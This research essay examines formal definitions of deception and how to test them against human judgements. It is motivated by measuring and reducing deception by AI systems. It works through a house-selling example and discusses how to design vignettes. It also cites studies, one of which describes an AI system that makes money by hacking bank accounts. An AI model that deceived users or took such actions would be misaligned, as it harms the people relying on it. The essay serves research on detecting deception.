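# Testing formal definitions of deception against human judgement

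## Formal definitions of deception and why they are checked against people

A formal definition of deception is a mathematical rule that takes a description of an interaction between two agents and returns either a verdict (deceptive or not) or a degree of deception. Philosophers have written such rules to understand signalling among animals. Computer scientists have written them mainly for AI systems, because measuring how often a system deceives its users, or training it to deceive less, requires a definition that a program can compute. A few of these researchers have tested their rules against human judgement. They describe interactions to people, often as short written stories (vignettes), ask whether or how much the speaker deceives, and compare the answers with the rule's output. The people who answer are called raters, and one rater's answer about one vignette is a rating.

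### Deceiving, lying and misleading

Most of the formal definitions either start from the traditional philosophical account of deception or depart from it. On this account, which Thormann takes from the philosopher James Mahon in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The attempt must therefore succeed. If an estate agent tells a customer something untrue, *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) counts this as deception only when the customer believes it. The agent must also cause the belief. If he wears an outfit that makes him look more expert than he is, but the customer already takes him for an expert purely on a friend's word, he has not deceived the customer with the outfit.

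Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker asserts, not on whether the listener is deceived. Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, reports wide agreement that a liar must assert something he disbelieves, and gives the example of a doctor whose dying patient asks whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son yesterday in good health and knows that he died soon afterwards. If the doctor answers "He's fine", she lies, even if the patient sees through it and is not deceived. If she answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", the answer is true, and most theorists and ordinary speakers would call it misleading but not a lie. Either answer deceives the patient if she comes away believing that her son is well.

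Philosophers dispute nearly every part of the traditional account. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites some who think that deception must be intentional, some who don't, and others who count leaving a person in a false belief by saying nothing as deception. Anyone who writes a formal definition has to take a side on these points because a program needs a definite rule, and different authors have taken different sides.

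### Sam, Luca and the missing garage

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) introduced an example in which a speaker, Sam, is selling a house to a listener, Luca. With some numbers added, the example is small enough to work through by hand.

Sam's house has no garage. Luca doesn't know this, and before Sam speaks, Luca thinks the probability of a garage is 0.5. A visit is worth +4 to Luca if there is a garage and −6 if there isn't, and staying at home is worth 0. Sam gains from any visit. He tells Luca that there is a garage.

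How far Luca's belief moves depends on how far he trusts Sam. In their 2025 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues model a naive listener who takes any stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. With ε = 0.05, Bayes' rule gives

P(garage | Sam says so) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

If Luca thinks there is a garage with probability p, a visit is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6 to him on average, so he goes only when p is above 0.6. At 0.5 the visit was worth −1 and he would have stayed at home. At 0.95 it looks worth 3.5, so he goes, finds no garage and loses 6.

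The 0.95 is an important assumption about Luca. A warier Luca, who knew that Sam would claim a garage whether or not it was true, would learn nothing from the claim and stay at 0.5. The 2024 paper defends the simple listener on the grounds that people mostly don't think anyone is deceiving them.

An interaction like this one, with every variable fixed, is a case. A vignette puts a case into words.

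### Definitions that ask what the speaker intended

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, stay close to the traditional account. A structural causal game is a diagram of an interaction. It has nodes for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and arrows for what influences what and for what each agent can see. In such a game, a speaker S deceives a target T about a proposition φ when

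S intends T's decision ∧ B_T(φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬B_S(φ)

Here B_T(φ) means that T believes φ, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula means that S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes something false, and S does not believe it.

This formula defines belief by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though certain that φ is true and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. Ward and colleagues chose this definition to avoid the argument over whether AI systems have minds that could hold beliefs. Luca is only 95% sure there is a garage, but he meets the condition because he visits, as he would if he were certain, and would have stayed at home had he known there was none.

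Sam's case is odder. Assuming he would say "garage" whether or not the house had one, his behaviour doesn't depend on the fact, so he doesn't count as believing either that there is a garage or that there isn't. He still meets the last clause of the definition, because Ward and colleagues follow the philosopher Thomas Carson in requiring only that the deceiver not believe the falsehood to be true. If they had required Sam to believe it false, he would not have counted as deceiving under their behavioural reading of belief.

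Intention gets a behavioural reading too, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, work out at length. To a first approximation, an agent intended an outcome o with its action a if some other action a′ would have been just as good for it once o was guaranteed:

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

where E[U] is the agent's expected payoff. Their example is Bob, who sets fire to his own garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money had been coming anyway, Bob would not have lit the fire, so he intended to get the money. A guarantee that the car would burn anyway would have changed nothing for him, so the car was a side effect. The full definition adds that no smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the inequality, which keeps side effects from slipping in alongside real reasons.

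If the visit had been guaranteed, telling the truth would have served Sam as well as the false claim did. So he intended the visit, every clause holds, and the definition counts his claim as deception. The definition still differs in one way from the traditional philosophical account it is based on, because its first clause concerns Luca's decision rather than his belief.

### Definitions that ask what happened to the listener

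Both Abdulhai papers leave Sam's mind out of it and measure the effect on Luca. The 2024 paper does this with regret, which is how much worse the listener does after hearing the speaker than he would have done by acting on his prior beliefs:

Regret = E[reward, acting on prior beliefs] − E[reward, acting on beliefs after the message]

Abdulhai and colleagues call the speaker deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (Their printed equation reverses the two terms, but only the order used here fits their description of the sign.) Luca would have got 0 by staying at home but got −6, so his regret is 6.

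The reward in the formula can be a practical payoff, the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or a mixture. The 2025 paper builds a separate measure from the accuracy idea. Belief misalignment is how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are after the conversation than before it:

Misalignment = (‖φ − b_after‖₁ − ‖φ − b_before‖₁) / n

Here φ is a list of facts, each coded 1 for true and 0 for false, and b is the listener's probability for each. The double bars mean the sum of the gaps between the two lists, and n is the number of statements the speaker made. Sam made one statement about one fact, so the result is |0 − 0.95| − |0 − 0.5| = 0.45. The same paper also reports a quantity called "deceptive regret", which differs from the 2024 regret. It adds up the sizes of the listener's belief changes regardless of direction, so an honest Sam who moved Luca from 0.5 down to 0.05 would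 also score 0.45.

The argument for looking at effects is that a sentence's truth is a poor guide to whether it deceives. The 2024 paper points out that a true statement can mislead, that a false one can bring a badly informed listener closer to the truth, and that every speaker has to leave something out. But judging by effects alone scores an honest mistake the same as deliberate deception. If Sam had misread the floor plan and sincerely believed in the garage, Luca's error would still rise by 0.45 and he would still lose 6. Thormann similarly objects that behavioural definitions of AI deception don't consistently separate deception from error.

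The two measures can also give different results. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) ask how to judge a case where a listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect his payoff, but they don't answer the question.

### Definitions from signalling games

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, begin with fireflies, some species of which have evolved to mislead their predators or prey. A firefly presumably intends nothing, so an account of deception that requires intention rules out much of the deception that biologists want to describe. Signalling games offer a way to define deception without intention. In these games, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. Each gets a payoff that depends on the state and the act.

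The best-known definition in this setting is Brian Skyrms's. As an online *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* summarises it, deception occurs when a sender benefits from a signal that lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one. For a signal m, a true state s and some false state s′:

[P(s | m) < P(s) or P(s′ | m) > P(s′)] and the sender gains

Sam's claim lowers the probability of the true state, no garage, from 0.5 to 0.05, and Sam gets his visit, so the claim again counts as deception under the definition. When there are only two states, the two conditions joined by "or" are equivalent, because lowering the probability of the true state always raises the probability of the false one. With three or more states, a signal can raise the probability of both the truth and one falsehood while lowering that of another falsehood, and it still counts as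 misleading under the definition.

Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's proposal and two alternatives are seriously flawed. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez found perfectly cooperative signalling arrangements, in which nobody exploits anybody, that still count as deceptive under Skyrms's proposal. *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* groups formal proposals under dishonesty, negative value of information (a close relative of regret), and misinformation with conditions on payoffs. It offers a new definition that also accounts for the population where the signalling happens.

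*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, an earlier paper by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), defines an *incentive* to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. The definition applies at an equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. The sender has the incentive if letting the receiver see the fact in question would remove the sender's influence on the receiver's decision and change how the receiver acts. The definition is deliberately broad, and covers an AI system that denies a human access to information the system itself doesn't have. It is far from obvious whether ordinary speakers would call that deceiving.

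### Why ask people, and what to ask of their answers

Sam counts as deceptive under all of these definitions, so his case can't help anyone choose between them. The choice depends on cases where the definitions give different results, and someone has to judge which result is right.

Carson, in a passage Viebahn quotes, argues that a definition of lying should fit people's intuitions about what counts as a lie. Lying is an everyday concept that raises everyday moral questions, so he places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to revise it. Viebahn finds little disagreement with this, but adds that intuitions may turn out to be inconsistent and that experimental findings often allow more than one interpretation. Carson's reasoning also applies to deception insofar as those who propose formal definitions claim to capture the everyday concept, and several claim something like this.

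Ward and colleagues supported their definition in 2023 by working through examples. In their war game, a signaller who is strong nine times in ten always defends, so the target never attacks. When the signaller is weak, this counts as deception under the definition. In another example, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. The receiving crew ends up with a false belief that the sender never intended, so this does not count as deception. A sincere wrong call by a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate also does not count. Each example shows what a particular clause of the definition is for, but the examples are weaker evidence about the everyday concept, because the authors both picked the cases and supplied the verdicts. When they write that "we would not say" the submarine deceived anyone, they are predicting how people talk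 without having asked them. The 2022 paper adds proofs, for instance that no agent has an incentive to deceive another about something the other can already see. Such proofs show that the definition behaves sensibly, but not that it matches anyone's judgement.

The other way to check a definition against human judgement is to collect ratings. For the 2024 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people ten interactions from each of three scenarios and asked for scores from 1 to 5. For the 2025 paper, 20 people scored 60 dialogues written by language models. Both papers report positive correlations between their measures and the human scores.

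A correlation of this kind combines agreement among the raters with agreement between the definition and the raters, which a test has to separate. Suppose the definition says that Sam deceived Luca, and five of ten raters agree. The opposite verdict would also match five raters, so the case is no evidence for or against any definition. If nine of the ten say that Sam did not deceive Luca, the case is evidence against the definition.

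The measure in the 2024 study tracked human ratings least well in a scenario about a nutritionist and a patient, which the study suggests may be because human judgements there are noisy. A definition that handled nutrition advice badly would produce the same result, and only a separate measure of how far the raters agreed could distinguish the two explanations. The main text of the 2025 paper likewise gives the correlation between its measure and the ratings, but no figure for agreement among the 20 raters.

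## Deciding which concept the definition should match

The same definition can pass or fail a test depending on which word the question uses. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 adults in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she is not in the hotel. She is in her office in two of the four versions, but in the other two she has gone out on errands without Ken's knowledge, so what he says is true. Kneer also varied whether Ken was an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Each person read one version and was asked, among other things, whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest and whether he actually did.

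The table gives the share who answered yes. Kneer reports the figures for lying, and the others follow from the coefficients of his regressions.

| Question | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did he intend to deceive? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Did he actually deceive? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

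Suppose the definition under test says that a speaker deceives whenever belief misalignment is above zero. When Ken's statement happens to be true, the guest ends up closer to the truth, so by this definition Ken has not deceived him. He has not deceived him under the 2023 definition by Ward and colleagues either, because the guest believes nothing false. When raters judged the human Ken, 84% said he did not actually deceive the guest, but only 25% said he did not lie, and 3% said he did not intend to deceive. A researcher who asked all three questions and picked one afterwards could report either a success or a failure. So the researcher has to choose the target concept, and make several related choices, before seeing any ratings.

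### Lying, deceiving, misleading or trying to deceive

Ward and colleagues' definition requires the listener to have a false belief, and belief misalignment and regret measure what happened to the listener, so the natural concept for all three to match is deceiving, in the sense of Kneer's third question. A definition of trying to deceive could not require the attempt to succeed, and a definition of lying would need a clause about what the speaker asserts.

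Lying also depends much less on the facts than deceiving does. Kneer describes an older experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay varied three features of a story in all eight combinations: whether the statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. The speaker's disbelief was the strongest predictor that people would call the statement a lie, and falsity was the weakest. When a speaker tried to deceive by saying something true that she thought was false, 70% still called it a lie. A rule that measures how far a listener moves from the truth would therefore be a poor definition of lying, even if it captures deceiving well.

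Ordinary speakers also distinguish lying from misleading, but they count some questions as lies, which a philosopher might not expect. Sam could ask Luca, "Would you like to see the garage first?" He would assert nothing, but the question presupposes a garage. Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, found that people judge insincere questions of this kind to be lies, even when they can choose "misleading" or "deceiving" instead. People judged cases of merely misleading behaviour differently. A study that uses "lying", "misleading" and "deceiving" interchangeably will therefore mix answers about different concepts.

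Many studies of attitudes to deception measure whether people find it acceptable. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, had 424 people judge stories in which a human or an AI system deceives on someone's behalf at work. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, asked whether a human or robot instructor may deceive a learner, for instance by falsely encouraging a patient who is bad at sorting pills. Both studies treat the behaviour as deception from the start, so the answers can't test a definition of it.

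A survey of 220 ChatGPT users by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, has a similar limit. The most common "deceptive" outputs users reported were over-simplifications (54%) and outdated information (42%). But the researchers did not require any intention to deceive, and they supplied the categories, so the survey doesn't show whether users would call an outdated answer deception if nobody had suggested it.

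### Category or degree, statement or conversation

Ward and colleagues' definition returns a verdict, while belief misalignment returns a number. Raters can answer in either form, and Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked for both. Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories:

- A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon.
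- A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house.
- A robot shop worker complains that carrying a couch will leave it sore.

The share who called the behaviour deceptive was 55% for the care robot, 73% for the cleaning robot and 55% for the shop robot. The average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were 62, 78 and 60.

The ratings and the yes-or-no answers broadly agree here, but they support different conclusions. An average rating of 62 could mean that most people find the care robot moderately deceptive, or that some find it completely deceptive and others not at all. On the yes-or-no question, 93 people said yes, 38 said no and 38 were not sure. If the definition only classifies cases as deceptive or not, the researcher can compare its result directly with these counts. If it returns a degree, the researcher can use it to predict which of two cases people will rate higher, or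 set in advance the degree above which a case counts as deceptive.

The same study gives some evidence that raters don't use "deceptive" to mean simply "bad". On average, they approved of the care robot's lie (+23 on a scale from −100 to +100) and disapproved of the shop robot's complaint (−39), yet they rated the two almost equally deceptive.

Another choice is whether raters judge one statement or a whole conversation. Suppose that Luca is unsure about five features of the house, at 0.5 for each. Sam describes four of them truthfully and lies about the garage. With the naive listener from the earlier example, Luca's error falls to 0.05 on four features and rises to 0.95 on the garage:

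Misalignment = (4 × 0.05 + 0.95 − 5 × 0.5) / 5 = −0.27

Luca moved closer to the truth over the whole conversation, so under the definition Sam did not deceive him. For the garage statement alone, the result is +0.45, which counts as deception. A rater who answers "yes, Sam deceived Luca" may well be thinking of the garage statement, even if the question is about the whole conversation. When Rosero and colleagues asked people which behaviour they had been thinking about, only 60% to 72%, depending on the story, explicitly named the one the researchers meant. The plan should either name the statement being judged or specify that the judgement covers everything the speaker said.

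### Whose concept it is

If a definition claims to capture the everyday concept, the raters should be lay people, whether or not ordinary opinion should have authority over technical definitions. Philosophers may answer differently, as Kneer illustrates with an example. Everyone at Sally's office knows that she is having an affair with Sue. Sally leaves a party with Sue and announces that she will drop her at home on the way. Some philosophers say that Sally lies without intending to deceive, because she can't fool anyone. Others deny that she lies. Most lay people in the studies Kneer cites say that such a speaker both lies and intends to deceive.

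The mental states people attribute to language models also often diverge from expert opinion, as Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Philosophers are still the right people to ask if the definition should match a distinction that philosophers draw, just as lawyers are if it should match a legal term. But pooling philosophers' answers with those of lay people would make it unclear whose concept the definition matched.

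### Applying the concept and detecting a lie

Kneer's readers knew where the manager was and where Ken thought she was. They had to say whether Ken's action counted as lying or deceiving, which meant applying a concept. Applying the concept tests a definition, but detecting a lie doesn't, because the rater sees only what someone said and has to guess whether they meant it. If a rater sees only Sam's sales pitch and says that he didn't deceive Luca, the rater may just believe that there is a garage.

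People are unreliable annotators of deception because they tend to assume others are honest, according to research cited in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025). The researchers took their labels from the writers instead. For a first set of 1,031 German texts, participants argued for a claim, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then reported whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim. Because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, the researchers revised the procedure for two later sets, one German and one English. Participants first chose a statement they strongly believed and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite claim.

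The linguistic cues that earlier research associates with deception did not correlate significantly with the labels in any of the three sets, and automatic classifiers did little better than chance. If the wording carries so little information about what the writer believed, a rater who sees only the text has almost no evidence for judging whether the writer was being deceptive.

Labels based on the speaker's own report settle what the speaker believed, which an observer usually can't know. But they can't replace raters in a test of a definition, because the rule that produces them (a statement is deceptive if it contradicts the speaker's belief) is itself a definition of deception. A formal definition that matched every label would only agree with that rule, which ordinary people might not accept. For example, they might say that someone who argues against their own view because a survey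 told them to isn't deceiving anybody. It would be better to include the speaker's reported belief in the vignette, along with the facts, and ask raters whether the speaker deceived the listener.

### A human or a machine as the speaker

Many of these definitions are meant for AI systems, so a researcher might want to make Sam a chatbot. Kneer concludes that people apply the concept of lying to artificial agents "in just the same way" as to humans. His figures support this for false statements. In both versions, 92% of participants said that Ken lied.

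I would put less weight on this result when considering other cases. When the statement happened to be true, 97% said that the human intended to deceive but only 78% said the same of the robot, a statistically significant difference. The gap for lying, 75% against 64%, was not significant. But assuming the 143 participants were split equally between the two versions, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −4 to +26 percentage points, so the data don't rule out a large difference. Readers were also told that the robot "thinks" the manager is in her office, so they didn't have to decide for themselves whether a robot can think. And the study predates ChatGPT, and many more people have had conversations with machines since its release.

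Two studies from 2025 suggest that the machine version of the concept depends on what readers assume about the machine. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people explained replies that didn't fit their context. They attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding 455 times when they thought an AI had replied, and 177 times when they thought a human had. The study was about irony, but a rater who thinks Sam the chatbot's false claim is a malfunction has a similar reason not to call it deception. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched either one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them, and the capacities studied included having intentions.

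Raters may also divide responsibility between a machine and the person behind it, and none of the definitions has a variable for that. Among those who read about the secretly filming robot in Rosero and colleagues' study, only 20% said that nobody else had been deceptive, and most named the owner or manager of the house. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. They gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45, though that story involved no deceit.

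So a first test should use a human speaker. If raters then reject the definition's verdict, doubts about machine minds can't be the reason. A second group can read the same vignettes in a version in which Sam is a chatbot. None of the definitions distinguishes human from artificial speakers, so each gives the same verdict in both versions as long as the formal variables stay the same. If fewer people say that the chatbot deceived Luca, the researcher should ask whether they accepted that it had the beliefs described in the story. If they did, the definition is missing something that matters to the ordinary concept. Otherwise, the two groups were judging different cases.

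### Writing down what would count as failure

Researchers can commit to these choices by preregistering them, which means filing a dated plan before collecting data. Because specialists disagree about cases like the shop robot's complaint, Rosero and colleagues preregistered a prediction that more people would be unsure whether it was deceptive than would be unsure about the other two stories. They rejected this hypothesis after 23% of people answered "not sure" for the shop robot, 22% for the care robot and 20% for the cleaning robot.

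The plan for testing a definition of deception should include at least one prediction that could easily turn out wrong. A prediction about the honest mistake in the Sam and Luca game is a good candidate, because the mistake counts as deception under belief misalignment but not under the traditional philosophical account. A short advance statement might read as follows.

The definition should match the ordinary concept of deceiving someone, as opposed to lying, misleading or trying to deceive. The raters are adult English speakers with no training in philosophy or law. They read that Sam, a human, tells Luca that the house has a garage, and they answer yes or no to whether Sam deceived Luca. Every vignette states whether there is a garage, what Sam believes, and what Luca believes before and after Sam speaks. Under the definition, Sam deceives Luca if belief misalignment is above zero. He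 therefore deceives Luca if he knows that there is no garage (misalignment +0.45), and also if there is no garage but he has misread the floor plan and sincerely believes there is one (also +0.45). He does not deceive Luca if he believes that there is no garage but there is one (−0.45). The definition fails if at least 70% of raters disagree with it in any of these three cases. If neither answer reaches 70% in a case, that case counts neither for nor against the definition.

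## Turning a formal game into a story people can judge

Raters can't judge a list of probabilities and payoffs, so someone has to turn each case into a short story. How to choose the cases is a separate problem. Once a researcher has a case, the writing goes in this order:

1. List every variable the definition uses, with its value in this case.
2. Write a sentence that conveys each value.
3. Cut the details that convey none of the values.
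4. Change one sentence to make a matched pair, which is two vignettes that differ in one formal variable and nothing else.

### A sentence for each variable

The definitions don't all use the same variables, so a story used to test several of them must include every variable that any of them uses. The list below gives the variables for the Sam and Luca game.

| Variable | Value | Sentence | Needed for |
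|---|---|---|---|
| True state | No garage | The house has no garage. | All the definitions |
| Speaker's belief | Sure there is no garage | Sam's floor plan correctly shows no garage, so he is sure there isn't one. | Ward and colleagues' definition |
| Listener's prior | 0.5 | He thinks this house is as likely as not to have one. | Misalignment, regret, Skyrms's definition |
| Trust | ε = 0.05 | Luca usually trusts sellers. He is now almost certain that there is one. | Misalignment, regret, Skyrms's definition |
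| Message | "Garage" | Sam tells him, "It has a garage." | All the definitions |
| Listener's payoffs | +4, −6 or 0 | Luca needs a garage. Even odds aren't enough to make him visit, and a wasted visit costs him an afternoon. | Regret, Ward and colleagues' definition |
| Speaker's payoff and aim | Gains from any visit | Sam wants Luca to visit the house. | Skyrms's definition, Ward and colleagues' definition |

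The third step is to cut details that aren't variables in any of the definitions, such as the number of bedrooms, Sam's tone of voice and the state of his bank account. But a detail that makes no difference to a definition still has to stay if readers would otherwise need to guess it to judge the story. For example, belief misalignment doesn't depend on what Sam believes, so a researcher who tests only that definition might cut the sentence about the floor plan. Readers would then have to guess whether Sam knew about the garage, and their guesses would differ.

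### The finished pair

In one version of the story, Sam knows that there is no garage:

> Sam is selling a house and wants Luca to visit it. The house has no garage, and Sam is sure of this from his floor plan. Luca needs a garage. He thinks the house is as likely as not to have one, which isn't enough to make him visit. Luca usually trusts sellers, so when Sam tells him, "It has a garage," he becomes almost certain that it does. He visits, finds no garage and loses an afternoon.

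In the other, Sam wrongly believes that there is one:

> Sam is selling a house and wants Luca to visit it. The house has no garage, but Sam's floor plan wrongly shows one, so Sam is sure there is one. Luca needs a garage. He thinks there is a 50% chance that this house has one, which isn't enough to make him visit. Luca usually trusts sellers. Sam tells him, "It has a garage." Luca is now almost certain that there is one. He visits, finds no garage and loses an afternoon.

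Belief misalignment and regret are the same in both versions, but on the traditional philosophical account, Sam deceives Luca only in the version where Sam knows the truth. The versions differ in a single sentence, so a large difference between the ratings must come from that sentence or from something readers infer from it.

In the earlier example, Sam misread the floor plan, but readers might blame him for carelessness, which is not a variable in any of the definitions. Putting the error in the plan avoids this. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, makes a similar distinction in its rules for annotators. Under those rules, an agent that relies on a corrupted tool result has not deceived the user if it had no reason to notice the corruption.

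### What is hard to put into a story

A story can naturally express a probability of 0.5 as "as likely as not", but "almost certain" might mean 0.8 to one reader and 0.99 to another. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the definition only has to classify the case, because any rise from 0.5 moves Luca's belief further from the truth. If the researcher wants to compare degrees of deception, the story should give numbers, even though "Luca thinks there is a 95% chance" sounds stilted.

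The listener's prior is the probability a story is most likely to leave out, because people rarely say what they believed before a conversation. Suppose Luca was already 99% sure of the garage and trusts Sam just as much. The same false claim, in the same words, then raises his belief from 0.99 to about 0.999, and the misalignment is about 0.01 instead of 0.45.

An example from Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) leaves out what a customer believed before the conversation. A support agent sells the customer a laptop with two of the five features he wants. Asked about a touchscreen, the agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel", and the customer ends up believing the laptop has all five features. The researchers give a misalignment of 0.6, which is three errors divided by five features. But if he had assumed all five features from the start, the misalignment under their formula would be zero.

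**Payoffs.** In a story, a loss of 6 has to become the loss of something specific, and readers have moral opinions about most things a person can lose. If Luca lost his savings instead of an afternoon, his belief misalignment would be the same and his regret much larger, but raters might also judge Sam more harshly for reasons unrelated to either. The listener's character can also affect the ratings. In a story from *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), which tests whether language models can deceive, a burglar asks which room holds a priceless painting. Sending him to the wrong room protects the owner, so raters who think this is justified might hesitate to call it deception. It is safest to keep the stakes small and the characters ordinary, then repeat the test with different stakes to see whether the ratings change.

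**Mixed strategies.** In many games a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose that Sam always tells the truth about houses with a garage, and falsely claims a garage for one in three of the houses without one. Luca knows this. When Sam claims a garage, Luca's belief rises to

P(garage | claim) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

He visits, because 0.75 is above his threshold of 0.6. A story about one false claim shows him losing 6. Over all the houses without a garage, he loses 2 on average, because Sam makes the false claim for only a third of them. Over all houses he gains, because half of them have a garage and earn him 4 each time:

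0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1/3 × (−6) = +1

So his regret is 6 for the visit in the story, 2 for houses without a garage and −1 overall. If the researcher averaged over all houses, the regret of −1 would make Sam altruistic under the 2024 definition. The researcher has to decide which of these figures the definition refers to and tell a story that covers the same cases. It is also hard to tell readers the probabilities without making Sam seem strange, because an ordinary estate agent doesn't roll a die to decide whether to lie. A sentence about his record ("Of the last thirty houses without a garage, he told buyers that ten had one") is more natural, but it also makes him look like a habitual liar.

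**Repeated play and common knowledge.** Definitions from signalling games often describe behaviour that has settled down over many rounds. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, asks whether a signal is still deceptive at that point. In its example, a predator copies the mating signal of its prey, and the prey eventually adapt. Once mates and predators are equally likely to send the signal, the prey can't use it to tell them apart, so it no longer misleads them.

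The equivalent for Luca is a market where every seller claims a garage and every buyer knows that sellers do this. Sam's claim leaves Luca's belief at 0.5, so his misalignment is zero. The writer of the story has to compress years of experience into a sentence such as "Luca knows that sellers always say this", and readers may wonder why Sam bothers to make the claim.

Common knowledge is even harder to convey in a story. A fact is common knowledge between two people if each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In one version of the burglar story, a colleague has warned the speaker that Richard knows about the plan to fool him. This adds one level and takes a long sentence, and each further level would need another. A public event works better. If Sam and Luca are in the same room when an announcement warns them that sellers may say whatever they like, readers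 can understand that neither is in doubt about what the other knows.

### Stating the speaker's aim or leaving it out

Stating the speaker's aim in the vignette causes one problem, and omitting it causes another. If the vignette includes the sentence "Sam wanted to trick Luca", a rater who answers that Sam deceived Luca may only be repeating that sentence. If the vignette leaves the aim out, raters supply one themselves.

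In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie measured what readers assume about a character's aim when a story doesn't state it. In the story, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and a man throws a switch that sends it down a side track, where it kills one person instead. Some participants read nothing about his aim, some read that he wanted to save the five, and some read that he wanted to kill the one. All the participants then chose which of these two aims explained why he threw the switch.

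| What participants read about his aim | Share who chose "to save the five" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.3% (59 of 60) |
| He wanted to save the five | 98.1% (53 of 54) |
| He wanted to kill the one | 32.7% (18 of 55) |

Telling people about the good aim made no difference, because almost everyone had already assumed it. About a third of those who read about the bad aim still chose the good one, so stating an aim doesn't guarantee that readers accept it.

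Levine and colleagues then reversed the numbers, so that throwing the switch saved one person and killed five. When the story didn't state the man's aim, 94.7% still thought he wanted to save the one person. But 29.8% thought his action was morally permissible, compared with 71.7% in the original story. Reversing the numbers greatly lowered people's approval but barely changed the aim they assumed, which is another reason to hold payoffs constant across a matched pair.

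Readers may not be as generous to Sam, because he has an obvious reason to want a visit, while the man at the switch had no obvious reason to want a stranger dead. If the story doesn't rule out an honest mistake, readers who give Sam the benefit of the doubt would assume one, and readers who distrust estate agents would assume a lie. A researcher can test which aim readers assume by copying the design of the train study. One group reads that Sam wanted Luca to have accurate information, a second reads that he wanted Luca to believe something false, and a third reads nothing about his aim. If the third group's answers resemble those of one of the other groups, readers probably assume the aim stated in that group's version.

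The finished pair avoids most of the dilemma by stating an aim that honest and dishonest sellers share. In both versions, Sam wants Luca to visit. This aim and Sam's beliefs give readers enough to decide for themselves whether he deceived Luca. The wording should also avoid "trick", "fool", "pretend", "admit" and "honestly", which hint at an answer.

Ward and colleagues' formula for intention depends on whether telling the truth would have served Sam just as well if Luca's visit had been guaranteed. The vignette can convey this without using the word "intended": "If Luca had already decided to come, Sam would have told him there was no garage."

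A story can also show what the speaker does and let people infer the aim. In *Moral Dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues point out that vignettes usually spell out what characters think. They instead used short animations in which one figure may push another into a fireball, and their model treats the effort a figure makes as a sign of how much it wanted the result. In a written story, Sam could look at the floor plan, put it in a drawer and then answer Luca. This is more like real life, where nobody sees another person's aims directly. But raters may infer different aims, so the researcher has to ask each of them what they inferred.

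Some definitions avoid the problem because they have no clause about aims. The rules in *AgentDecept* leave out intent, but silence counts as concealment only if the speaker knew the missing fact, the fact mattered, and the user would be left with a false understanding. A story for a definition like this still has to make clear what the speaker knew.

### One story can fit several models

The same story can be modelled in more than one way, and the choice of model can change the verdict even when the definition stays the same. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, show this for causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. A simple model has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws and whether the bottle shatters. The two throws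 play the same role in this model, so under the definition of causation they use, both count as causes. If the modeller adds a variable for each rock, recording whether it hits the intact bottle, only Suzy's throw counts.

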